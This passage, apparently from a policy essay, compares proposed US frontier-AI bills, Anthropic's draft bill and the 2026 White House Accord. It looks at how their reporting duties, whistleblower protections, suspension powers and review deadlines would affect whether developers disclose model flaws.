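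According to the summary, developers may redact published reports to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Redaction protects them from competitors and hackers, but the officials most likely to sue would still read the unredacted versions in some cases. Congress could reduce that risk by giving prompt and complete reports the same use immunity that pilots' reports have.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees can pass on concerns that no company report would contain. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would also have protected them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The official summary of the July FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. Restoring one would place little burden on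 the government. In the Southwest case, Congress learned from two inspectors how badly the FAA had handled the airline's disclosure.

The proposals differ most in how easily bad news about a model could delay its release. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

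Anthropic's draft has similar thresholds but requires a judge to order the halt. Both proposals also require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they find an imminent risk. The government would receive these findings even if the developer did not want to share them.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only one federal officials could use against an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft would bar all other agencies from suspending models. Developers currently have no such protection, as Anthropic found in June. A mandate with a narrow hold power could therefore make it safer for developers to admit an ordinary flaw than it is under the present voluntary system, as long as the White House respected the limits. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, but Bullock, who is not defending the company, also thinks distrust of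 the executive could justify weaker emergency powers.

The MONITOR Act would make every release depend on approval, so even a modest flaw could cause a delay. Like drug companies seeking approval, developers would have strong reasons to produce evidence and to leave out anything that weakened their case. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. If so, the Act might do little further damage to candor, because developers already have to worry that a bad result will delay a release.

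The American AI Security Act would also require a review before release, but the NSA would have only 30 days to complete it, with a possible extension of another 30. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would bind both sides, as the harmless controls in the trust experiments did, and the deadline would limit how long a candid answer could delay a release. However, a company might answer slowly so that the review period expires, unless the law pauses the deadline while information is missing.

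The SAFE AI Act's timetable could be a problem because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Developers would first experience the new regime as a threat to their releases, well before they had got used to the evaluators or learned what standards to expect. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to outsiders. This would give developers more reason to look for flaws, as in the earlier worked example, but would also make it riskier to keep written warnings on file.

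None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have prevented states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revised version would let more protective state rules stand.

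A developer might then have to report the same incident to federal, California, New York and EU authorities, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline. Any inconsistency between the reports could become evidence against the developer, so its lawyers would probably insist on using the same carefully agreed wording in all of them. A common reporting form would reduce that pressure without weakening the states' rules.

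Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote.

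### The White House Accord

In the meantime, the Trump administration has relied on a written promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

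Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, rejected that approach in October. He argued that companies racing each other for profit can't be relied on to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. His argument is about safety, but it applies to candor too, because a developer that discloses a flaw and delays its model may lose customers to a rival that says nothing.

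The Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors could be the first outsiders to regularly check what developers tell CAISI, if the companies let them read internal test results and report their findings to the government. New York's 72-hour reporting duty begins on 1 January.
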